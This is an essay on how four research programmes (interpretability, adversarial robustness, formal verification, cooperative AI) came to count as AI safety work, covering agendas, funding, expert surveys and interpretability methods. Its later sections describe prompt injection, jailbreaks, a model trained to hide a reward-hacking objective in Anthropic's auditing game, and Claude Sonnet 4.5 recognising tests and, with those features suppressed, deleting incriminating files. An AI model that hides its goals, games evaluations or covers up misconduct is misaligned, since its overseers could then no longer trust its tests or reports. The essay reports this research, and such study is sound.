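# How research programmes become part of AI safety: interpretability, adversarial robustness, formal verification and cooperative AI

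## What makes a research programme part of AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to prevent large-scale accidents and large-scale misuse involving advanced AI. An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a very capable system might pursue a goal that its developers never meant to give it, and resist their attempts to correct it. Misuse is harm that a person intends and causes with an AI system's help, such as an attack on a power grid. The AI developer xAI drew much the same distinction in its safety framework, its written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI sorted the risks into "malicious use and loss of control".

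Interpretability, adversarial robustness, formal verification and cooperative AI all have advocates who present them as ways to make advanced AI safe. Each is a research programme, meaning that many groups work on it over years and share problems, methods and standards of success. AI companies now use work from interpretability and adversarial robustness to test and guard their models. Formal verification and cooperative AI have attracted money and support but are used much less.

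### A field without agreed borders

Researchers do not agree on what makes a topic part of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions. The broadest, the Safety Conception, includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as research on biased algorithms. The Catastrophic Conception covers only or mainly work on catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception defines the field by method and includes projects that apply the techniques of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. This would exclude philosophical arguments about what goals an advanced system might acquire.

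The catastrophic reading reflects the field's origins, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about threats to humanity's survival from machines with general intelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broadest conception because they think narrower ones sideline useful work without judging it on its merits. A narrower definition, based on large-scale accidents and misuse, leaves out most research on bias and privacy, but it fits the claims that advocates of the four programmes have made, which mostly concern large-scale harm.

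*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in "non-adversarial environments" and assigns attackers to the separate field of security. Taken strictly, this definition excludes adversarial robustness from AI safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act, uses the same definition but calls robustness "often necessary but not sufficient for safety". The survey's position is easier to defend, because the public includes attackers and a model that behaves well only until someone attacks it is not safe to release to the public.

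There is a similar disagreement about self-driving cars. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch defines AI safety to cover them as well as superintelligences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, deals with general-purpose AI, so self-driving cars are outside its scope. A proof about a car's braking controller is therefore AI safety research under Critch's definition but not under the Singapore Consensus.

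These disputes have practical effects because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the borders of a discipline influence who collaborates with whom, what funders support and whom governments treat as an expert. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that a field identified with human extinction will repel researchers who work on safety for other reasons. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Their search was bound to find robustness research because it looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", although they dropped papers that stated no safety motive. The review is good evidence of how much a broad definition includes, but weaker evidence of which work people in the field treat as central.

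### The four programmes

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. A neural network computes its output through a long series of numerical operations, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those operations. Older methods gave a coarse picture, such as a map of which parts of an image most affected the answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the computations themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a "bottom-up approach", one that begins with a network's basic components. A typical question is whether a model's internal activations contain the true answer even when the model gives a false one.

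Adversarial robustness is the study of how models behave on inputs chosen to make them fail, and of defences against such inputs. Work on it usually starts from a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, an AI assistant might read web pages for a user and also have access to that user's email. An attacker cannot alter the assistant but can hide instructions in a page, a technique known as prompt injection. Researchers would then test whether any wording gets the assistant to forward the user's messages.

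Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range. For an image classifier *f* and a picture *x*, a specification might require that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than some small amount ε. An attacker needs to find only one *x′* that breaks this rule, whereas a verifier tries to prove that there are none. Even a successful proof doesn't show what happens outside the range, or whether the rule was the right one to require. Casper and Mindermann use "verification" more broadly, for any qualitative or quantitative justification that a system meets its specification, so people who call for verification are not always asking for a proof.

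Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people with differing interests can reach outcomes better for all of them. Many of its problems resemble the public goods game, in which, for example, four players can each pay into a pot that the organiser doubles and splits equally. A player who pays in one dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, so each does better by keeping the money, but all four end up richer if everyone pays than if no one does. AI agents that act for different owners could face a similar choice between contributing and leaving it to the others. Critch thinks cooperation between separately trained agents could prevent destructive conflicts, but warns that it might also let machines collude at people's expense.

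### Membership on conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offers fellowships to doctoral students in "AI existential safety" and uses its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* to decide what qualifies. It defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, as extinction would. Research on interpretability and verification counts only "to the extent that" it helps people analyse whether a system's future behaviour, perhaps in unfamiliar situations, could cause such a catastrophe.

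This condition can separate two formal verification projects that use the same mathematics. Suppose one student proves that a driving system never steers into an obstacle at low speed. The Future of Life Institute calls collision avoidance valuable but puts it outside the fellowship's scope unless it belongs to a coherent plan for applying the work to existential risk. A proof about how a model behaves when its inputs drift away from its training data could qualify if the student means to extend the method to far more capable systems.

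The definition does not name adversarial robustness or cooperative AI, but it excludes neither. It includes research on cybersecurity threats to advanced AI and work on any problem that an earlier analysis of existential risk has identified as important. A weakness of this rule is that it depends on researchers' own accounts of where their work leads, and applicants who want funding can write those accounts after choosing the work.

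### Theories of impact

A theory of impact describes the steps by which a research result is supposed to reduce harm from AI. A complete theory has five parts: a result, a tool, a user of the tool, a decision that changes, and a harm that people avoid as a consequence.

In interpretability, for example, researchers might find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies deliberate deception (the result) and build a detector for it (the tool). If a company's testing team (the user) detected the pattern in a new model, the company could hold the model back and retrain it (the decision), so that the public never received a model that deceives people dangerously (the harm). Any of these steps can fail. The pattern may not carry over to the next model, or the company may release the model anyway because a rival is about to release its own.

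One programme can have many theories of impact. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, listed 19 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. The list includes auditing models before deployment, making such audits a normal part of a company's due diligence, and giving regulators tools to write rules around. A small discussion group rated faster progress on alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend) highest, and help for regulators and trust between rival developers lowest. Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

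Not everyone accepts the list. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* objects that researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact, that interpretability had shown little ability to predict it, and that success in the field might make AI more capable as well as safer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give researchers a questionnaire for assessing how a paper bears on existential risk. They also caution against requiring each paper to address a particular failure directly, because accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes. Research that only makes a safety feature cheaper may still matter if it leads later developers to include the feature. This is a fair objection to using the five-part chain to judge whether research is worth doing. The chain only shows who would have to use a result,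 and for what, before the result could affect a particular decision.

### Five degrees of connection

A theory of impact describes what researchers hope their work will achieve, not what other people have done with it. There are five degrees of connection between a programme and AI safety.

1. A safety agenda names the programme. A safety agenda is a published statement of which technical problems researchers should solve to reduce large-scale harm from AI. Inclusion may mean little, since agendas can be very long. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced one in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020) that relates twenty-nine research directions to existential risk.
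2. Funders pay for it as safety work. The fellowships in the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover five years of tuition, with a $40,000 annual stipend at American, British and Canadian universities, though the institute is taking no applications in autumn 2026. Its list of results includes a paper on cooperation among language-model agents, so money can reach a topic that the funder's definition does not name.
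3. Its researchers publish with safety researchers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come from AI companies, safety organisations and universities. A shared byline shows that people work together. It does not show that anyone uses what they find.
4. An AI company adopts it, meaning that staff apply its methods to the company's own models. They may do so for reasons that have nothing to do with large-scale harm, such as reliability.
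5. Someone relies on it for a decision, such as whether to release a model.

Programmes need not pass through these degrees in order. A company's security staff may depend on a defence that isn't on any safety agenda, and a programme can receive grants for a decade without influencing a release decision.

### The withdrawal test

A company can describe a technique in public without letting it influence anything, so a public description doesn't prove that the company relies on it. If a release decision, a company's safety framework or a rule would have to change without a programme's results, then the programme is being relied on.

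A company's framework might forbid the release of a model with dangerous biological knowledge unless skilled testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards, the measures added to a deployed model to prevent misuse. Without the methods of adversarial robustness, nobody could check that condition, and the company would have to rewrite its framework or withhold the model. A company might also include interpretability findings in a system card, the report it publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, even though tests of the model's outward behaviour had already settled the decision to release it. The release would go ahead without those findings, so the company has adopted interpretability, but the programme is not load-bearing.

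The test concerns something that has not happened, so applying it takes judgement. That judgement is firmer when a company or regulator has put its conditions in writing, because outsiders can read what it has committed to. It is harder when another method could soon do the same job, because losing the first method would then change a procedure but perhaps no decision.

Passing the test does not show that the work is good, because developers can rely on evaluations that are unreliable. Casper and Mindermann report that AI developers almost universally evaluate what their models can do, and that high-stakes deployment decisions rest on risk assessments. They also report that some models have begun to show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated, which undermines trust in some of the results.

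A programme is peripheral if safety agendas name it or funders support it, but no decision of this kind depends on it. Funding it may still be worthwhile. Critch argues that governments find it hard to demand what looks technically impossible, so research done years ahead can make a later rule feasible. But advocates of any unused programme can make the same argument, and it does not help identify which of them will turn out to be right.

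A programme can also leave AI safety by succeeding, when it becomes ordinary engineering and people stop counting it as safety work. This has largely happened to preference learning, in which developers train systems on what people want or like. Critch scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 1 out of 10 for 2020, and expected 0 by 2030. A likely reason, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika, is that users prefer more capable models, so training on their preferences can also improve the product. Companies then pay for the research themselves, so a count of safety grants would fall just as the methods came into general use.

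## Which fields did safety agendas ask for?

Safety agendas are public and dated, so they show what researchers wanted before anyone knew which programmes AI companies would use. Six agendas published between 2015 and 2026 cover most of the field's growth. The earliest gave formal verification a prominent place but had no heading for interpretability.

### The agendas of 2015 to 2021

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about making AI beneficial, with a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. They split the technical work on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. Verification meant formal proof, and validity meant making sure that a system with the proven properties does no harm that its designers forgot to rule out. For example, a proof that a delivery robot never exceeds walking pace does not show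 that it will stop for a child. Security covered manipulation by outsiders, and control covered people's ability to correct a running system.

Formal verification was attractive in 2015 because it had already worked outside AI. Computer scientists had proved that an entire operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware, matched its specification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark hoped that AI systems could run on verified software like this. They discussed attackers under the heading of security and had no heading for interpretability or for cooperation between AI systems.

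*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016, turned the subject towards experiments on machine learning. Its five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success), the oversight of work that people lack the resources to check in full, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. The last is related to adversarial robustness, but it concerns inputs that differ from the training data by accident rather than because an adversary designed them. The paper praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but as the achievement of a neighbouring field. Security and transparency appeared only in a list of related topics, even though Olah would become one of the best-known researchers in interpretability.

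ARCHES, Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda, was the first of the six to cover cooperation at length. Many of its research directions concern several people, several AI systems, or both. It has separate directions for transparency and for the formal verification of machine learning systems, but none for adversarial robustness.

It got one the following year in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. They sorted the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which included using machine learning to defend computer systems. Adversarial robustness was one of the two main parts of robustness. Interpretability overlapped with monitoring, where the paper called for ways to find functions hidden inside a model, such as a trigger an attacker had planted during training. Formal verification and cooperative AI had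 no headings.

### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy issued the *TAIS RFP*, a request for proposals in technical AI safety. It describes 21 research areas, with a star on the seven favourites and a dagger on three for which applicants would face a high bar.

About seven of the 21 areas belong to interpretability, depending on how one counts. They range from finding the basic variables in a model's computation to building detectors that read its internal activity while it runs. Only one has a star, the area on applying interpretability techniques to practical goals. Applicants had to compare their methods with the best "black-box" alternative, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy set this condition because researchers who had tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting its internal features had done no better than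 they could with a well-written prompt. It gave a dagger to designing more transparent models from scratch because, in its view, the topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

Two of the starred areas belong to adversarial robustness, though neither is quite what a security team would ask for. One covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, and unprovoked misbehaviour, which Open Philanthropy preferred. The other covers alternatives to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Proposals in this area had to improve the model itself, so filters or monitors placed around it did not qualify. Yet Casper and Mindermann describe monitoring and intervention methods as nearly ubiquitous among the most capable AI systems, although developers differ in how rigorously they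 apply them.

None of the 21 areas has formal verification or cooperative AI in its title. Formal proof comes up in the area on small "toy" networks, where one suggested project would test whether understanding a network better allows shorter proofs about its behaviour. Discussion of several AI models together mostly concerns the risk that they will cooperate too well, for instance by sending each other coded messages to break their developers' rules undetected.

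The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives cooperative AI and formal verification more room. Casper and Mindermann devote a section to trustworthy interaction between agents, which need the skills to cooperate but must also withstand agents that don't cooperate. Formal verification is the main example in a section on quantitative verification. Proofs could cover, for example, code written by AI and the measures that contain an AI system. Adversarial robustness has its own section, and mechanistic interpretability shares one with psychological studies of models.

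| Agenda | Interpretability | Adversarial robustness | Formal verification | Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) | No heading | Within security | Own area | No heading |
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Related topic | Related topic | No heading | No heading |
| ARCHES (2020) | Own area | No heading | Own area | Several areas |
| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | Overlaps with monitoring | Own area | No heading | No heading |
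| Open Philanthropy (2025) | About seven areas | Two areas | No heading | No heading |
| Casper and Mindermann (2026) | Shares an area | Own area | Main part of an area | Own area |

The six rows don't represent independent opinions, because some people were involved in more than one agenda. Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both the 2016 and the 2021 agenda, and Russell and Tegmark, who put verification on the 2015 list, sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

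It is also easy for a field to get a section in a broad consensus document. Casper and Mindermann give policymakers a shorter list of the research that experts judge most urgent, sorted by type of risk. It includes defences against prompt injection and adversarial tests of several agents working together, but not formal verification or mechanistic interpretability.

### Critch's ratings

Most agendas don't rank their contents, but in a 2020 post Critch gave ten existing research areas marks out of ten, which he called "entirely subjective". The list didn't include formal verification or adversarial robustness, but it did include close relatives of adversarial robustness and cooperative AI.

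Interpretability scored 8 for helpfulness to existential safety, tied with accountability research for the highest score. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, scored 2. Out-of-distribution robustness, the study of how systems cope with conditions unlike those in training, scored 1.

Critch based the low marks mainly on how companies would fund and use the research, rather than on whether it would succeed. Companies need robust systems before they can sell them, so he expected the industry to pay for that work anyway, and thought further progress would mostly lead to earlier releases. He thought multi-agent learning would mainly help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines, which might endanger people. Interpretability scored well partly because institutions that depend heavily on AI may become opaque to one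 another, and some transparency between them would make it easier to cooperate.

Critch's score of 2 for multi-agent learning is a poor guide to his view of cooperation in general, because he gave a 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions. That field includes mechanism design, the design of rules under which self-interested parties reach a good joint result, and much of cooperative AI draws on the same ideas.

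Critch's neglect scores fell from 2015 to 2020 in all three areas, and Critch forecast further falls by 2030. Interpretability went from 8 to 6 to 2, because developers would want to understand their systems to improve them faster. Out-of-distribution robustness went from 5 to 3 to 1. Multi-agent learning went from 5 to 4 to 0, because agents that train against one another keep creating new challenges for learning algorithms.

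The forecast for interpretability looks sound so far, though perhaps not for the reason Critch gave. He had a commercial purpose in mind, whereas Casper and Mindermann report that some leading developers use interpretability for safety, to supplement their tests for misalignment. They also write that researchers have made progress on cooperation in multi-agent learning but that nobody has yet applied these techniques to the most capable systems. This doesn't refute the forecast of 0, because a research area can be popular while the part that matters for safety remains neglected. Critch doubted that multi-agent learning would become more civic-minded as it grew.

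### Research that makes a rule possible

The ratings rested on a theory about how technical research affects government. Critch uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI to have, or to avoid, some effect on society as a whole, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. Researchers can help by first anticipating a demand, then showing that it can be met, and then supplying the methods for meeting it.

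The argument depends mostly on the middle step, because governments rarely demand what looks impossible. A large company can call a demand impossible, and may sincerely believe it, when the necessary methods are ten years away, but that claim is harder to sustain once the methods exist. It is also harder for a company to call a demand unreasonable after a competitor has met it. On this view, fairness and interpretability research answered demands that people were already making, while computational social choice prepared for one still to come. Critch insisted that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if exaggerating would make a rule easier to pass.

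Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and co-author of *Concrete Problems*, challenged the low score for robustness. He suspected Critch was assuming that a company releases a product once it meets a fixed standard of reliability, so that better methods only lead to an earlier release. But a company might instead weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed, and then better methods would also make the released product more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that one can treat it as the only factor.

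Later evidence gives Christiano some support. Casper and Mindermann report that developers have greatly increased the effort it takes to break their models' safeguards, although skilled attackers still succeed. If developers had kept to a fixed standard, that effort should have stayed about the same from one release to the next. The evidence isn't decisive, because models became more dangerous over the same period and developers may have raised their standards to match.

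Christiano's other objection used Critch's own arithmetic. Suppose people perform an AI operation a million times and a single failure would be catastrophic. If each operation is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them are safe with probability *p*^1,000,000. For that to reach even 55%, *p* must be about 0.9999994. Critch asked how anyone could know an operation was this safe after only a thousand successes in a controlled setting, when conditions keep changing. Christiano pointed out that this is essentially the question out-of-distribution robustness research tries to answer. Critch had acknowledged the connection but counted it towards the area's educational value, which scored 4.

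Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted the theory about governance but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that most demands will take the form "make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase in ordinary language. His example was a rule that language systems must almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. A developer would first work out which behaviour counts as P and train the system to produce it, then use robustness research to make sure the behaviour holds in every situation. If this is right, preference learning and robustness, the two areas with the lowest marks, are among the most useful for meeting governance demands.

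A third critic, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, questioned whether missing technology holds up regulation at all. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. They could demand the same of AI developers without any new research. This is a good answer for rules about how a company works, but less convincing for rules about a model's internals, such as a ban on hidden goals, because even perfect records would not let an inspector check whether the model complied.

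### The 2025 expert survey

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a wider group to rank research topics. They divided the field into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers to take part between December 2024 and March 2025, but only 53 did. Respondents chose the categories they knew well and rated the topics within them.

Raters marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each topic. The first, on importance, was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Formal verification averaged 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability,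 which gives 11.80. They left out 29 topics that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

| Programme | Topic in the survey | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI and related work | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 18.35 | 7 |
| | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 8 |
| | Safety in multi-agent interactions | 17.63 | 11 |
| | Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 11.25 | 56 |
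| | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 9.80 | 64 |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 13 |
| | Feature and circuit analysis | 10.86 | 60 |
| Adversarial robustness | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 12.19 | 51 |
| | Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 9.75 | 65 |
| Formal verification | Formal verification of AI systems | 11.80 | 54 |

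The ranks vary more within programmes than between them. Respondents wanted ways to measure and secure groups of AI agents, but they gave low scores to mechanism design, which is closer to the core of cooperative AI. They also wanted researchers to test and apply interpretability methods, but were much less keen on feature and circuit analysis, the detailed work of breaking a model's computation into parts. Respondents disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about any other topic but one, while applying interpretability was among the topics with the most consensus.

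The exact positions mean little. Only four people rated jailbreak defence. If one of them had given it an extra point each for importance and tractability, its score would have been 14 and it would have risen from 51st to about 37th. Formal verification had 11 raters, so its modest result is somewhat more reliable. Adversarial robustness in vision systems, the classic form of the subject, received so few ratings that it dropped out of the ranking.

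The scoring method also puts well-funded fields at a disadvantage. Respondents judged what an *additional* $10 million would achieve, so a topic on which companies already spend heavily could score low for that reason alone. The survey was meant as a guide to where a donor might start, not as a forecast of the research that developers would rely on.

### Did an early place on an agenda predict later use?

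Getting an early place in these six agendas did not reliably lead to a field's methods being used. Formal verification was the first to have its own area, in 2015, yet Casper and Mindermann write in 2026 that its methods are neither common nor practical for the most capable AI systems. Interpretability and cooperative AI followed in 2020, and of those two, developers have taken up only interpretability. Adversarial robustness came last, in 2021, and its methods are now a standard part of how companies test their models. Four programmes are too few to conclude that early attention does harm.

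An agenda may have more influence when it comes with funding. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million through its call, according to O'Brien and colleagues, and the areas it chose favoured the two programmes that companies now use. But by 2025 that choice could have been a result of companies' adoption as easily as a cause of it.

Agendas may also be poor predictors of which research gets used, because researchers often write them to draw attention to work that others will neglect. Critch, for example, gave robustness the lowest mark because he expected companies to pay for it anyway. That expectation was more useful for predicting use than the mark itself.

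## How did interpretability come to inform release decisions?

The people who developed interpretability brought it into AI companies. Chris Olah, one of the first to study the internals of neural networks systematically, worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. By September 2025, Anthropic's researchers were examining a new model's internals before its release. It is less clear whether their findings have ever altered a release.

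### From feature visualisation to circuits

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron turns numbers from the previous layer into one new number. In 2017 Olah and two colleagues at Google described feature visualisation, a technique for finding out what makes a particular neuron respond. It starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to raise that neuron's number. After many steps the noise may turn into something like a dog's snout, which suggests what the neuron detects.

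The article appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped launch that year. *Distill* published interactive diagrams alongside the text, so readers could look through many neurons themselves instead of relying on a few the researchers had picked.

Knowing what a neuron detects doesn't explain how the network detects it. Olah's group, by then at OpenAI, took up that problem in the Circuits papers, which *Distill* began to publish in 2020. They proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gives the example of a car detector that uses input from wheel detectors responding below the car. A researcher can check such a claim by examining the strengths of the connections, or by deleting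 one and seeing whether the detector still works.

Other neurons responded to several different things. One in the Circuits papers responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A circuit that runs through such a neuron is hard to interpret because nobody can tell which of these things the neuron is responding to.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the founders made interpretability central to the company and shifted its focus from images to language models. They soon found simple mechanisms, such as one for copying. If "Mrs Okafor" has appeared earlier in a text, a later "Mrs" makes the model more likely to write "Okafor". Interpretability researchers need access to the numbers inside a model, but outsiders can usually only send text to a commercial model and read its answer. At Anthropic, the researchers had this access because they worked in the same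 company as the people who trained the models.

### How the mechanistic branch became separate

*A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) describes two approaches to understanding machine learning systems, both dating from the 1980s. One is to build models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of questions. The other is to train an opaque model and then study it. The second approach became more urgent after 2012, when a neural network beat its competitors in a well-known image recognition contest.

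Much of the field known as explainable AI, which the American defence research agency DARPA helped to fund, tried to justify individual decisions to the people who used them or were affected by them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Some popular kinds hardly changed when the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, so those maps can't show what the network has learned. Olah adopted the word "mechanistic" partly to distance his work from such methods.

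Researchers in language processing had also been studying the insides of models for years. In probing, one of their standard methods, they train a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe tell the history of the two communities and distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrowest technical sense, mechanistic research makes a causal claim about how a model produces its output. More loosely, it is any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to the community that formed around Olah's work, or to the whole field of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe think these meanings multiplied because the field had divided.

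Method alone therefore doesn't explain why the mechanistic community's research counted as AI safety and the language researchers' mostly did not. The mechanistic community shared members and forums with people worried about large-scale harm from AI, whereas the language researchers came from linguistics and computer science and had their own questions. When AI companies began to audit models before release, they used probing and other simple methods alongside the newer ones.

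### Sparse autoencoders

According to Amodei, only a few neurons in language models were easy to interpret. The vast majority mixed many unrelated words and concepts, like the neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Interpreting the network therefore requires finding those combinations.

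A sparse autoencoder does this in five steps.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. Each activation is a list *x* of *d* numbers.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list of scores, *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), with one score for each candidate feature. *W* and *b* are numbers that training sets, and ReLU replaces any negative score with zero.
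3. A decoder, which has a direction *v* of length 1 for each feature, tries to rebuild the activation as *x̂* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*v*ₘ, usually with a constant added.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the loss as small as possible: *L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ). The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the scores, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero.
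5. Researchers, or another AI model, read the passages on which a feature scores highest and give it a label.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts. Dogs have the direction (1, 0), contracts (0, 1) and rain (0.6, 0.8), so the first neuron responds to both dogs and rain. A sentence produces the activation (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the loss depends on the scores as follows.

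| Scores for dogs, contracts, rain | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first two rows both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty favours the one that uses a single concept. The third row does slightly better still, because its smaller penalty outweighs its small error. A weakness of this loss is that it would favour rain even if the sentence really was about dogs and contracts, because it rewards short explanations, which are only sometimes true.

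Researchers can also change what a model does by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, a technique called steering. Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei reports that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

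### The auditing game

To test whether interpretability could expose a dangerous model, researchers needed a model with a known fault. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one group at the company built such a model and four other teams tried to find the fault.

The fault involved the reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They used made-up documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had little else in common, so this was good evidence that the model had a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. At first it readily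 disclosed this objective, so the researchers also trained it to conceal its reasons.

The auditing teams knew none of this. They could all investigate the model, but only three teams had access to its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Their methods ranged from chatting with the model to writing the first words of its answer in the hope that the rest would reveal something.

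The three teams with access to the training data found the hidden objective, and the team without access failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The winning team gave the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that were active. One feature led the team to the documents about reward models, and it worked out the rest from those.

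Anthropic then tried a simpler method, searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and found the incriminating documents just as well. But the autoencoder had an advantage when the researchers started from a symptom. A search based on an omelette recipe with chocolate found only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the work didn't establish whether interpretability is valuable in real audits, where there may be no small set of documents that explains the fault.

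The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own version of the exercise to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the faulty model so that people outside Anthropic could practise on it. Such a game avoids a problem that *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies in real audits, where auditors who find nothing wrong have no way of knowing whether they missed something.

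### The first internal audit before a release

AI companies often test a model in staged scenarios where it could easily get away with misconduct. A model that recognises the scenario as a test may behave well for that reason alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an attempt to measure this effect by examining the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Anthropic believed this was the first such "white-box" audit of a leading model before release.

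The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the staged scenarios, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those whose activity had grown most. The auditors then suppressed these features and several related ones while the model worked through 100 scenarios. They also suppressed directions they had found more simply, by subtracting the activations for a prompt about a real situation from those for a prompt about a fictional one.

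Without any interference, the model said in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be facing a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing most of the directions produced misbehaviour rates between 0 and 5%, but suppressing some raised the rate to as much as 8 or 9%. In one scenario, the model played an office assistant that had leaked company secrets. It normally refused to cover up the leak, but with one direction suppressed it deleted the incriminating files.

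As a check, the auditors suppressed ten randomly chosen features, and the model did not misbehave. The effect therefore wasn't just a result of damaging the model. The auditors could not rule out that some of the directions combined test recognition with something closer to ethics, so that suppressing them weakened both. The results also varied between sets of scenarios, and in one about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

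These figures show that a perfect score in a staged test can depend partly on the model recognising the test, though they don't measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic took some reassurance from a comparison with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any interference.

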